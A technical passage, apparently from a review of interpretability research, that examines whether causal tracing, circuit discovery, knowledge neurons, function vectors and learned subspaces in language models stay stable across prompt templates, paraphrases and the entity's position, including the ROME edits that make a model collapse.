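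ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to predict. Edits can therefore succeed outside the traced layer, but this doesn't show that causal tracing measures nothing. Hase and colleagues regard it as a reasonable localization method. When they changed the editing problem to resemble tracing, by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer despite a noised entity, the tracing effect predicted success to some extent. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

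In a similar case, Benz and colleagues changed GPT2-XL's answer about Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany by editing layer 17, the default. Causal tracing would have selected layer 7, and editing there gave similar results.

If rewording a prompt shifts the localization result from layer 12 to layer 20, an edit doesn't necessarily have to move with it. This may not hold for interchange interventions, which may work at fewer layers than ROME. ROME writes a new association into the weights and can optimize it to produce the desired answer, whereas an interchange intervention can only copy a value that the model computed for another entity.

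### Circuits found with different templates

A traced layer is a single site, while a circuit is a set of connected components, usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, that researchers credit with performing a task, together with the connections among them. An entity's vector might be the same in two prompts while the circuits differ, because a circuit also includes the components that carry information to the final token and turn it into an answer.

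To find a circuit, researchers compare a clean prompt with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. They score each connection, or edge, by its contribution to the difference in the model's output, and keep the edges with the largest scores. To test the circuit, they run the clean prompt but hold every edge outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt. Let $d(x)$ be the model's preference for the right answer on the clean prompt $x$, measured as the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. With $\tilde{x}$ for the corrupted prompt and $d_C$ for the preference when only circuit $C$ responds to the clean prompt, the circuit's faithfulness is

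$$\Phi(C) = \frac{d_C(x) - d(\tilde{x})}{d(x) - d(\tilde{x})}$$

Suppose the preference is −0.30 on the corrupted prompt and 0.50 on the clean one. A circuit that brings it to 0.42 recovers 0.72 of the 0.80 difference, so its faithfulness is 0.90. Its unfaithfulness, the distance from a perfect score of 1, is 0.10.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied why rewording a prompt can lead to a different circuit. For each task, they took 1,000 samples written in different templates and found a separate circuit for each sample. They measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common.

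For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, the samples fell into two groups of templates. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Ranking all the model's edges by importance and projecting the rankings into two dimensions gave the same two groups. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. The evidence from that second task is weaker for GPT-2 small, because even circuits with about 20% of the model's edges did not reach their faithfulness threshold.

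The agreement templates differ in structure as well as wording. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb must agree with a noun near the start of the sentence, so the model has to move information about that noun to the final token. In "The teachers the parent", the verb must agree with the last word, where the information is already available. These prompts could require different attention heads even if the model handles agreement in one consistent way. Changing "{E} is a city in the country of" to "{E} is located in the country of" alters much less, since both prompts require the model to move information from the entity to the final token. Changing a plain sentence to a JSON record may be closer to the agreement case, because it also changes which tokens surround the entity and what form the answer takes.

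Wu and colleagues tested two circuits on each other's prompts, the sentences about senators and teachers. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.126, which corresponds to 164 shared edges. On the teachers prompt, the full model preferred the right verb form by 0.12. With the senators circuit in place of the prompt's own, it preferred the wrong form by 0.22. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reversal of the intended effect. But every edge outside the circuit still had its value from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that carried no useful information could also leave the model preferring the wrong form. Without the model's preference on the corrupted prompt, we can't distinguish a reversal from no effect. On the senators prompt, the teachers circuit gave a preference of 0.26 for the right form, compared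 with 0.34 for that prompt's own circuit.

From these results, Wu and colleagues argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because a task can appear in an unlimited number of templates and a circuit found with the available ones may fail on the next. This conclusion depends on how often a new template requires a new circuit. Their agreement dataset contains 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and in GPT-2 small these formed only two clearly separate groups. If most new templates also fell into one of those groups, two circuits could describe the task almost completely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to predict which templates use the same circuit, so this possibility remains open.

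The overlap between templates was also much higher in some other models. Wu and colleagues gave small transformers trained on code two tasks, closing a string with the right quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" and "elif". In the larger of two dense models, circuits from different templates had an average overlap of 0.37 on the first task and 0.39 on the second. Each circuit contained about 5% of the model's edges, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.03.

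An overlap of 0.37 is hard to interpret without other comparisons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two circuit-finding methods to six tasks and five models. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23 when the units were attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the more established method, had an overlap of 0.56.

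How consistently a model appears to handle a task also depends on the size of the units in the circuit. With that same method, Li and Subramani found that a median of 88.6% of the attention heads and blocks in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. When the units were individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%.

### Different circuits that do the same work

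Low overlap between circuits does not settle whether they work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by running circuits found with one kind of input on other kinds. Their inputs differed in token frequency, not in template. In the main task, the model had to copy from a sequence. After "A B C D" and some unrelated tokens, it read "A B C" again and had to continue with "D". The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the models' training data. A fifth set of prompts mixed the bands.

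Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models and repeated the search three times for each set of prompts, with fresh data each time, which gave 75 circuits. The repetitions show how much a circuit changes when the kind of input stays the same, a comparison missing from the Eiffel Tower and Space Needle cases.

They then collected the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts, which they call the universal core, and the edges that appeared for only one set. If the edges found only for rare words carried out a computation specific to those words, for example, adding them to the core should improve accuracy on rare words much more than on common ones. Transfer efficiency measures this as the average gain in accuracy on the other sets divided by the gain on the set the edges came from.

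| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on original set | Gain on other sets | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 92.6% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96.4% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97.0% |

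In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.366, and two from the same band overlapped by 0.385. Most of the apparent difference between bands therefore came from repeating the search, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. The edges found for only one set of prompts improved accuracy almost as much on the other sets.

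The range of 81% to 97% describes the gains from those added edges, not the accuracy of whole circuits. Whole circuits also transferred well on average. In Pythia-1.4b, their accuracy was 88% on the original set and 86% on the others. However, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which included most of the edges in the others.

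Redundancy can explain how one mechanism produces several circuits. The search method tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. If two routes through the model carry the same information, removing the first has little effect because the second still works. The second is then necessary and stays in the circuit. A slight difference in the data can change which route the search removes first. The two resulting circuits then contain different edges, although the full model uses both routes for every input.

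Several checks support this interpretation. Edges found for at least three of the five prompt sets accounted for almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model larger than Pythia-70m. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between frequency bands and found the states interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue required copying from the prompt and another required recalling a memorized answer. Separate tests confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components in six of these models, and the circuit comparisons detected the difference in both structure and function.

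The transfer figures depend on how researchers disable edges outside the circuit. The figures in the table come from replacing those edges' values with values from a corrupted prompt. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used average values instead, transfer efficiency ranged from 66% to 96% and was lowest for Pythia-1.4b. The remaining advantage for the original set was not statistically significant in any model.

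These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, because changing word frequency leaves every relevant token in the same position, while changing a template can move the important word or alter what the model must do with it. The overlap between Wu and colleagues' two groups of agreement templates was close to zero, far below the lowest overlap between frequency bands. The model may well use different mechanisms for some of those templates. Showing this would require applying circuits from many templates to one another's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with circuits from different frequency bands.

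None of these circuit experiments involves entity attributes. The copying task includes the answer in the prompt, and subject–verb agreement depends on grammar, whereas answering which continent Paris is in requires knowledge stored in the model. The circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues also combine all token positions, so they can't show whether the computation at a particular token, such as the last token of an entity's name, changes with the input. The copying task does clearly show, however, that the same mechanism can occur in different locations.

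The same could be true of the Eiffel Tower. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so restoring the state at any of many layers may let the model recover "Paris" about equally well. If restoring layer 12 in "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" works almost as well as restoring layer 16, then the traces for that prompt and for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" largely agree, despite peaking four layers apart. If restoring layer 12 has no effect there, the difference between the two wordings is real and needs an explanation.

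## Whether an intervention found with one wording works with another

Circuits with few edges in common can perform the same function, so comparing lists of components doesn't show how much a prompt's wording matters. A more direct test is to change the components found with one wording and check whether the answer to a paraphrase changes too. The effects of changing individual feed-forward neurons often don't transfer to paraphrases. Interventions on directions and subspaces of the residual stream have transferred much better, although the tasks in those tests differ from RAVEL's.

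### How an attribution method picks out knowledge neurons

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. Each computes an activation from the token's vector, and the block adds the neuron's output weights, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. Researchers call a neuron a knowledge neuron if an attribution method traces the recall of a fact to it.

For the prompt "The capital of Flanders is", the standard method (integrated gradients) raises one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of "Brussels". Let $\bar{w}$ be the normal activation and $P(w)$ the probability of "Brussels" when the activation is $w$. The neuron's score is

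$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\gamma\bar{w})\,d\gamma = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The second step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, which applies because only this one neuron varies. If the probability is 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. A high score therefore means removing this neuron alone would make the answer much less likely on this prompt. If two neurons do the same job and either is enough, both can score close to zero.

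In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons across many prompts. They kept the neurons that reached 20% of the top score on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remained. This search drops a neuron that matters in only one wording, so the final set doesn't show how much the results differed between wordings.

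### How much the neurons for paraphrases overlap

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, instead kept a separate set of neurons for each wording. They used ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences with several paraphrases for each relation. They dropped two relations that had no paraphrases, which left 27,610 facts in 36 relations, such as a country's continent or a person's native language. They searched for neurons in GPT-2, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with three attribution methods, integrated gradients and two refinements of it.

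If a few fixed neurons store a fact, every paraphrase should lead to the same set. For a fact with $k$ paraphrases, let $N_i$ be the set of neurons for paraphrase $i$. Chen and colleagues define a strict consistency score, which counts the neurons found in every set, and a relaxed one, which counts those found in more than one. Both divide by the number of different neurons in all the sets together:

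$$\mathrm{CS}_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\left|\bigcap_i N_i\right|}{\left|\bigcup_i N_i\right|} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CS} = \frac{\left|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } N_i\}\right|}{\left|\bigcup_i N_i\right|}$$

Suppose four paraphrases give the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, {6, 7} and {3, 8}. Together they contain eight different neurons. Neurons 2 and 3 each occur twice, so the relaxed score is 2/8, or 0.25. No neuron occurs in all four sets, so the strict score is 0.

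Chen and colleagues use the relaxed score because one search error is enough to remove a neuron from the strict count. They class a fact as inconsistent if its score falls below a threshold. One threshold is fixed at 0.1, and the other is set with Otsu's method, which finds the cutoff that best separates the scores into two groups. The table gives the share of facts that all three attribution methods class as inconsistent. Average scores are given as ranges over the three methods.

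| Model | Threshold | Inconsistent facts | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | about 0.15 (Otsu) | 53% | 0.24–0.29 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.10 | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama2-7B | about 0.17 (Otsu) | 70% | 0.25–0.30 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.10 | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama3-8B | about 0.08 (Otsu) | 70% | 0.14–0.16 | 0.03 |

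In Llama3-8B, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.08 reduces the inconsistent share from 77% to 70%, so a fair number of facts lie close to the cutoff. In the other two models, Otsu's threshold is above 0.10 and the share rises. Chen and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0.04 to 0.80 with integrated gradients, and some facts fell below all of them. The existence of inconsistent facts is better supported than any particular percentage.

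The label "consistent" overstates the agreement between paraphrases. In Llama3-8B, consistent facts average 0.16 to 0.19 at the fixed threshold, so more than four-fifths of the neurons found for them appear with only one paraphrase. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these facts may not be fully consistent. They also report a significant difference between the two groups' scores (p < 10⁻⁶), but they split the facts into groups by that same score, and with so many facts almost any cutoff would give a significant difference.

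A fact can get a low score even when its paraphrases have much in common. Suppose a fact has ten paraphrases and the search returns six neurons for each, three that are the same for all ten and three that occur only with that paraphrase. Half of each set is shared, but together the sets contain 3 + 30 = 33 different neurons, so the score is 3/33, or 0.09, and the fact counts as inconsistent.

### Erasing and updating facts through one paraphrase's neurons

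Chen and colleagues then edited the neurons' weights. To erase a fact, they set the weights to zero. To update one, they subtracted twice the old answer's word embedding from the weights and added twice the new answer's. They made each edit once with the neurons for a single query and once with the union of the neurons for all its paraphrases.

The table gives the erasure results for Llama3-8B. The scores measure success on the original query, success on its paraphrases, and how well the model preserves unrelated answers, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a rise indicates general damage.

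| Facts | Neurons erased | Original query | Paraphrases | Unrelated queries | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | one query's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | one query's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | union | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | union | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For consistent facts, erasure using the neurons found with one query worked about as well on paraphrases (0.30) as on the original query (0.28). For inconsistent facts, it almost never carried over, scoring 0.34 on the original query and 0.04 on paraphrases. The pattern was similar in GPT-2, where the score fell from 0.55 on the original query to 0.47 on paraphrases for consistent facts, and from 0.50 to 0.09 for inconsistent ones. Updates in Llama3-8B also carried over for consistent facts (0.30 on the original query and 0.29 on paraphrases) but not for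 inconsistent ones (0.29 and 0.08).

The consistency score therefore predicts whether an edit will transfer, but it is a poor measure of how much of its effect will transfer. In Llama3-8B, edits to consistent facts transferred in full even though the neurons for those facts were mostly different for different paraphrases. A few shared neurons may produce most of the effect.

Success on the original query was low throughout, which is a known weakness of editing knowledge neurons. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which such edits changed the targeted fact between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. In their own experiments on grammar, suppressing the neurons for singular or plural shifted the probabilities of many words but changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. A failure on a paraphrase is therefore informative only when compared with the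 success rate on the original prompt.

Erasing the union of neurons raised the paraphrase score for inconsistent facts from 0.04 to 0.40, but this does not test new wordings, because each paraphrase had contributed its own neurons to the union. The edit also more than doubled perplexity and lowered the score for unrelated queries from 0.90 to 0.50. If that score is the share of unrelated answers the edit preserves, the model lost half of them. Some of the apparent success on paraphrases could then be general damage. Erasing an equal number of random neurons would help measure that damage.

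### Whether the neurons belong to the query or to the fact

Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for an inconsistent fact are tied to the query rather than the fact. They call this query localization. In their account, each wording has its own neurons, and attention selects among them. If "The capital of Flanders is" and a paraphrase of it both lead to "Brussels", they may do so through different neurons.

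They support this by suppressing or amplifying several sets of neurons while the model answers one query. The query's own neurons strongly affected the answer's probability. For inconsistent facts, the neurons for the query's paraphrases had much less effect, especially the set common to all the paraphrases. Weakening the strongest attention links lowered the activations of the query's own neurons but had little effect on the paraphrases' neurons or randomly chosen ones.

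Some of these results follow from how the neuron sets were made. The attribution method selects neurons by their effect on one query, so suppressing them is bound to have a large effect on that query. When few neurons occur with even two paraphrases, the set common to all the paraphrases contains few or no neurons to suppress. We would also expect the attention result from the architecture, because a neuron's activation depends on a vector to which attention has already added information from other tokens.

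The differences between the neuron sets could also arise because the attribution method is noisy, missing neurons that matter for every wording and adding others that matter only slightly. Chen and colleagues note that if paraphrases did have the same neurons, any differences between the sets would come mainly from the method. Using three methods only partly guards against this, because all three derive from integrated gradients.

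Results from their improved editing method give the rival interpretation some support. The method ranks neurons by $0.7\mu - 0.3\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's scores over the paraphrases. A neuron that scores 0.5 on each of three paraphrases gets 0.35, while one that scores 1.2, 0.15 and 0.15 gets only 0.20, despite having the same mean. Erasing the top-ranked neurons for inconsistent facts in Llama3-8B gave a paraphrase score of 0.30, the same as for consistent facts edited through one query, and raised perplexity by only 9%.

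Chen and colleagues regard this as evidence for query localization. But it also means that many inconsistent facts have neurons that work across wordings, which a search on a single query does not isolate. The selection used several paraphrases, so it is unclear how well these edits would work on new paraphrases.

A cutoff can also exaggerate disagreement, since a neuron just above it for one paraphrase and just below it for another counts as a difference. Niu and colleagues avoid this by comparing complete patterns of attribution scores. Their measure ranges from 0 when the patterns are perpendicular to 1 when they are parallel, and for two prompts it is the absolute cosine between the patterns. Several ParaRel relations scored between 0.37 and 0.68, which is substantial agreement. The setup differs from Chen and colleagues', so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

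Noise can't fully explain the results. When tested on the original query, erasing the neurons found with that query was slightly more effective for inconsistent facts than for consistent ones in both Llama models, and only slightly less effective in GPT-2. The search had therefore found neurons that mattered for that wording. The neurons that matter most for a fact probably do depend on the wording, but a smaller set could still matter for every wording. Chen and colleagues speculate that consistent facts are those a model has learned well. If so, RAVEL's filtering, which keeps the cities a model knows best, may favor facts whose neurons are unusually stable across wordings.

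Niu and colleagues go further and argue that feed-forward blocks store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Using ROME, the weight-editing method from the tracing experiments, they changed GPT2-XL's completion of "To treat my toothache, I should see a" from "dentist" to "lawyer". With "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" in place of "toothache", the edited model still answered "dentist". After another edit made the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still described Rome as the capital of Italy.

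Tests that change the entity's name or reverse the relation are harder than tests that only change the template. In earlier work that Niu and colleagues cite, edits succeeded about 90% of the time on rephrased prompts but only 50% on consequences of the edited fact, such as the city where someone studied after their university was edited. The 90% figure is closer to RAVEL's setting, because RAVEL's templates leave the entity's name unchanged.

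### Function vectors carried between templates

The vector at a prompt's final token depends on the whole template, so a vector taken from one template might not work in another. Nadaf (2026) tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* using function vectors. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, whereas a RAVEL feature represents one entity's attribute value.

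To extract the vector for the template "The capital of {X} is", Nadaf ran 15 prompts with five worked examples in front and the same 15 without examples. The function vector is the average residual stream at the final token in the first group minus the average in the second. With $v_t$ for the vector from template $t$, the intervention on a new prompt without examples is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, v_t$$

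where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The final sentence has the same wording in both groups, so anything it contributes equally to both averages cancels. This should help the vector transfer.

The study covers 12 tasks, including two that resemble entity attributes (a country's capital and an object's color). Each task has eight templates in four styles, such as "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =", "What is the capital of {X}?" and "For the country {X}, the capital is". The study tested a vector from each template on the other seven, which gives 56 directed pairs per task and 4,032 across six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B).

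The table gives accuracies for the base Llama-3.1-8B model on the nine tasks where the vectors worked at all, meaning accuracy above 0.10 on their own templates.

| Task | No vector | Vector from same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.08 | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Object to color | 0.03 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
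| Synonym | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Capitalization | 0.07 | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.357 | 0.340 |

Vectors from a different template worked almost as well as vectors from the same template. The loss, averaged over tasks, ranged from 0.019 to 0.058 across the six models. Transfer between two styles, such as from a question to a function call, was no worse than transfer within a style (0.438 compared with 0.424 in base Llama).

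The average loss is small, but individual templates differ widely. When vectors were extracted and tested on the same template, accuracy on the capital task was 0.88 for "country_capital: {X} →" but 0.22 for "{X}'s capital city is". For antonyms, accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.92. Vectors that worked well on their own template also tended to work well on others, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. A researcher who tried only "{X}'s capital city is" might conclude that base Llama has no useful vector for capitals, although most of the other templates yield one.

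Nadaf also tested whether vectors that point in similar directions transfer better. In a regression that already included the task, adding the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variance in transfer accuracy. Two templates can yield rather different directions with the same effect, so comparing directions cannot replace running the intervention.

Nadaf interprets the vectors as abstract instructions that do not depend on the template's style. The accuracy scores also fit a more modest explanation, that the capital vector could carry the answer format more than the relation between countries and capitals. Every template already names its task, yet base Llama's accuracy on capitals rises from 0.08 to 0.84 when it sees five examples, so the examples may mainly prompt the model to give a short, direct answer. Adding the capital vector to a prompt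 about colors would help separate the two explanations. It would also test for the kind of side effect that RAVEL's Iso score measures and steering accuracy does not.

The reported accuracies use the best strength and layer from a sweep, so they don't show whether different templates favor the same layer. Nadaf used activation patching to look for the relevant layer. The model received a vector from the wrong template in one run and a vector from the right template in another. Copying the residual stream at one layer from the second run into the first shows how much of the lost accuracy that layer can restore.

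Recovery averaged over all layers and cases was only 0.10 to 0.30, depending on the model. This isn't a rate of successful transfer, because if 8 of 32 layers restored everything and the rest nothing, the average would be 0.25. For past tense, plural, first letter and antonym, some layers gave full recovery in most models. For reversing a word or flipping the sentiment of a sentence, no layer recovered anything in five of the six models.

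In base Llama, recovery peaked at layers 12–18. Nadaf says this closely matches the layers where adding a vector works best, but for capitals the best layer for adding it averaged 6.5. As with causal tracing and ROME, the layer where a method locates the effect is not necessarily the best layer for intervening.

### A learned alignment under changed instructions

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used a method closer to RAVEL's, with interchange interventions on a learned subspace. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model tuned to follow instructions. In their task, the prompt gives a price bracket and a dollar amount, and the model must say yes if the amount falls within the bracket and no otherwise.

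Their best-supported hypothesis is that Alpaca checks whether the amount is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then combines the results. Suppose the base prompt has the bracket 2.00–7.00 and the amount 1.00, so the answer is "No". The source prompt has the bracket 3.00–8.00 and the amount 5.00. If a subspace encodes the result of the lower-bound check, copying it from source to base should make the model treat 1.00 as high enough. Since 1.00 is also below 7.00, the answer should change to "Yes".

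Wu, Geiger and colleagues used Boundless DAS to find the subspace. This version of DAS also learns how many dimensions to swap. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model's answer matches the one the hypothesis predicts. They then kept the learned subspaces fixed and changed the prompts.

| Prompts | Variables tested | Accuracy without intervention | Best IIA |
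|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, varied brackets | both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated text added in front | both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no" | both bounds | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Training bracket, 5.49–8.49 | lower bound | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New bracket, 2.51–5.51 | lower bound | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The best IIA for the subspace for both bounds fell by only 0.03 when the researchers added one of 20 unrelated prefixes or changed the answer words. For comparison, a random rotation reduced IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one of the best sites. The map of scores over all layers and tokens also stayed much the same, which matters because the best IIA could come from a different layer or token after each change. With the added prefixes, the map's correlation with the original was 0.99.

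For "True" and "False", the correlation was 0.87. Excluding the top three layers at the final token raised it to 0.92, which suggests that those layers already combine the result of the comparison with the word the model is about to produce. The form of the answer also varies between RAVEL's templates, so a subspace from a late layer at the final token may fail on a new template only because the answer takes a different form.

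Testing on changed prompts also exposes subspaces that work only on the training task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of an untrained Llama model with random weights, which could not do the task. The learned subspace reached an IIA of 69% at some tokens, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but its IIA fell to 0% on every changed prompt.

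The Alpaca results suggest that an intervention found with one wording could also work with another in RAVEL, but the tasks differ. Alpaca computes the two variables from numbers in the prompt, whereas a model has to recall a city's continent from stored knowledge. RAVEL's pairs also often combine a JSON record with a plain sentence, which is a harder test than two prompts with the same instruction.

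### Paraphrases and larger changes of prompt

More recent work suggests that rewording a question matters less than changing the kind of prompt. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) examines how a model's representation of the same item changes with the question. The researchers fitted transformations that account for the change from a source question to a target question, then replaced the target with paraphrases not used in the fitting.

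In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the target question was "What emotion does this text express?", with three paraphrases. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that also takes images, the target question asked for a picture's artistic style. The scores for the paraphrases closely followed those for the original question in all but the earliest layers, where a token's vector may still depend heavily on the exact words. These scores compare representations, not answers, so they don't show whether the transformations would have the right effect as interventions. Another limitation is that all the paraphrases were plain questions.

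*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests a larger change in wording, adding an instruction to a bare statement. Its probes predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in very similar directions, while those trained on bare statements pointed in a different one. When an instruction asked the model to judge correctness, the bare-statement probes often became much less accurate on factual statements. Their accuracy on arithmetic statements was less affected.

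This is indirect evidence about subspaces for entity attributes, because an intervention may still work where a probe fails. But it is a reason not to assume that an intervention that works on paraphrases will work on templates in general. An experimenter who compared only differently worded instructions would have found the truth direction stable and missed the change that came from adding an instruction.

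## The position of the entity and the token that is changed

Adding an instruction or a worked example to a prompt also moves the entity further from the start. In "{E} is a city in the continent of", the city comes first, while in "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. {E} is in", it comes after a full sentence. The template determines the entity's position, but the researcher chooses which token's state to replace. The entity's position matters most when it is the first token, because a left-to-right model processes that token differently from all others.

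### Why the first token has an unusual state

The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block multiplies its normalized vector by the same matrix in every prompt. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects in Llama and Qwen models. The multiplication pushes almost any first token toward one direction. An early feed-forward block then turns that direction into very large values in a few coordinates, called massive activations. In Llama2-7B, they appear in the second layer and last until a layer near the top cancels them.

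Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in each model's vocabulary at the first position. In Llama2-7B, 99.65% of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and in the other models at least 98.4% did. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions.

These values affect everything else in the vector because each block first rescales its input to a standard length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

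Here $d$ is the number of coordinates. For example, rescaling turns the vectors of two hypothetical first tokens, $(1000, 1, -1, 2)$ and $(1000, -2, 3, 0)$, into roughly $(2, 0.002, -0.002, 0.004)$ and $(2, -0.004, 0.006, 0)$. The residual stream still contains the differences between the two tokens, but the next block receives almost the same input for both.

Measurements in several models are consistent with this. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B pointed in nearly the same direction for all inputs after only two layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar convergence in Qwen3-4B, where the massive activations emerge at layer 7. If a city's name is a single token in first position, later tokens may therefore have to pick up its identity in the earliest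 layers, before the massive activations obscure it.

### Edits that ruin the whole model

Position can matter a lot in model editing. A single ROME edit sometimes causes a model to collapse, meaning it can no longer predict ordinary text. Benz and colleagues tried three edits on GPT2-XL to see when this happens.

| Prompt | New answer | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is located on the continent of | Antarctica | one token, at the start | perplexity about 50 times higher |
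| The capital of Germany is | Paris | one token, mid-sentence | no damage |
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of | Australia | several tokens, at the start | no damage |

The three prompts differ in country and relation as well as position, so they would be weak evidence on their own. But they match a pattern that *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found in a larger set of facts. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly every subject that caused a collapse was a single token at the start of the prompt.

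Yang and colleagues traced the collapse to a division in ROME's update. ROME represents the subject by a key, which is the activation inside a feed-forward block at the subject's last token. It computes an average key $\bar{k}$ by placing several random prefixes before the subject. The original code also used $k^u$, the key without any prefix, and divided the update by

$$\big(C^{-1}\bar{k}\big)^\top k^u$$

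where $C$ is a fixed matrix computed from many keys. For most subjects, $\bar{k}$ and $k^u$ are similar, and in GPT-2-XL this number had an average size of 9.60. For the subjects that caused a collapse, the average was 0.04, because a first token's key differs so much from the key for the same word after a prefix. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 9.60 makes the update 240 times larger.

Using $\bar{k}$ in both places prevented the collapse. The highest perplexity after any of these edits to GPT-2-XL fell from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently traced the problem to the mixture of keys and found that using only unprefixed keys also solved it. The collapse therefore results from a flaw in ROME's code that the first token's unusual state exposes.

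Position still affected results with the corrected method. When the prompt began with the subject, edits to the former collapse cases succeeded only 5% of the time in GPT-2-XL and 31% in GPT-J. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix before the same prompts, the success rate was 100% in both models. An intervention computed with the entity in the middle of a prompt can therefore fail when the entity comes first, even if the question is the same. The prefixes were among those used in editing, so this test doesn't show how well the edits work after other text. Success on paraphrases also remained low, at 17% and 33%.

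Yang and colleagues then investigated why the keys were unusual. In the encoder of T5-3B, where the first token can attend to later ones, its representations did not differ noticeably from those of other tokens. They also gave the first token the second token's position embedding, which should remove the problem if position information alone caused it. This reduced the average perplexity of the collapsed GPT-2-XL models from 19,878 to 1,398, but did not help in GPT-J or Llama2-7B. Both results fit the explanation that the first token is unusual mainly because it can attend only to itself.

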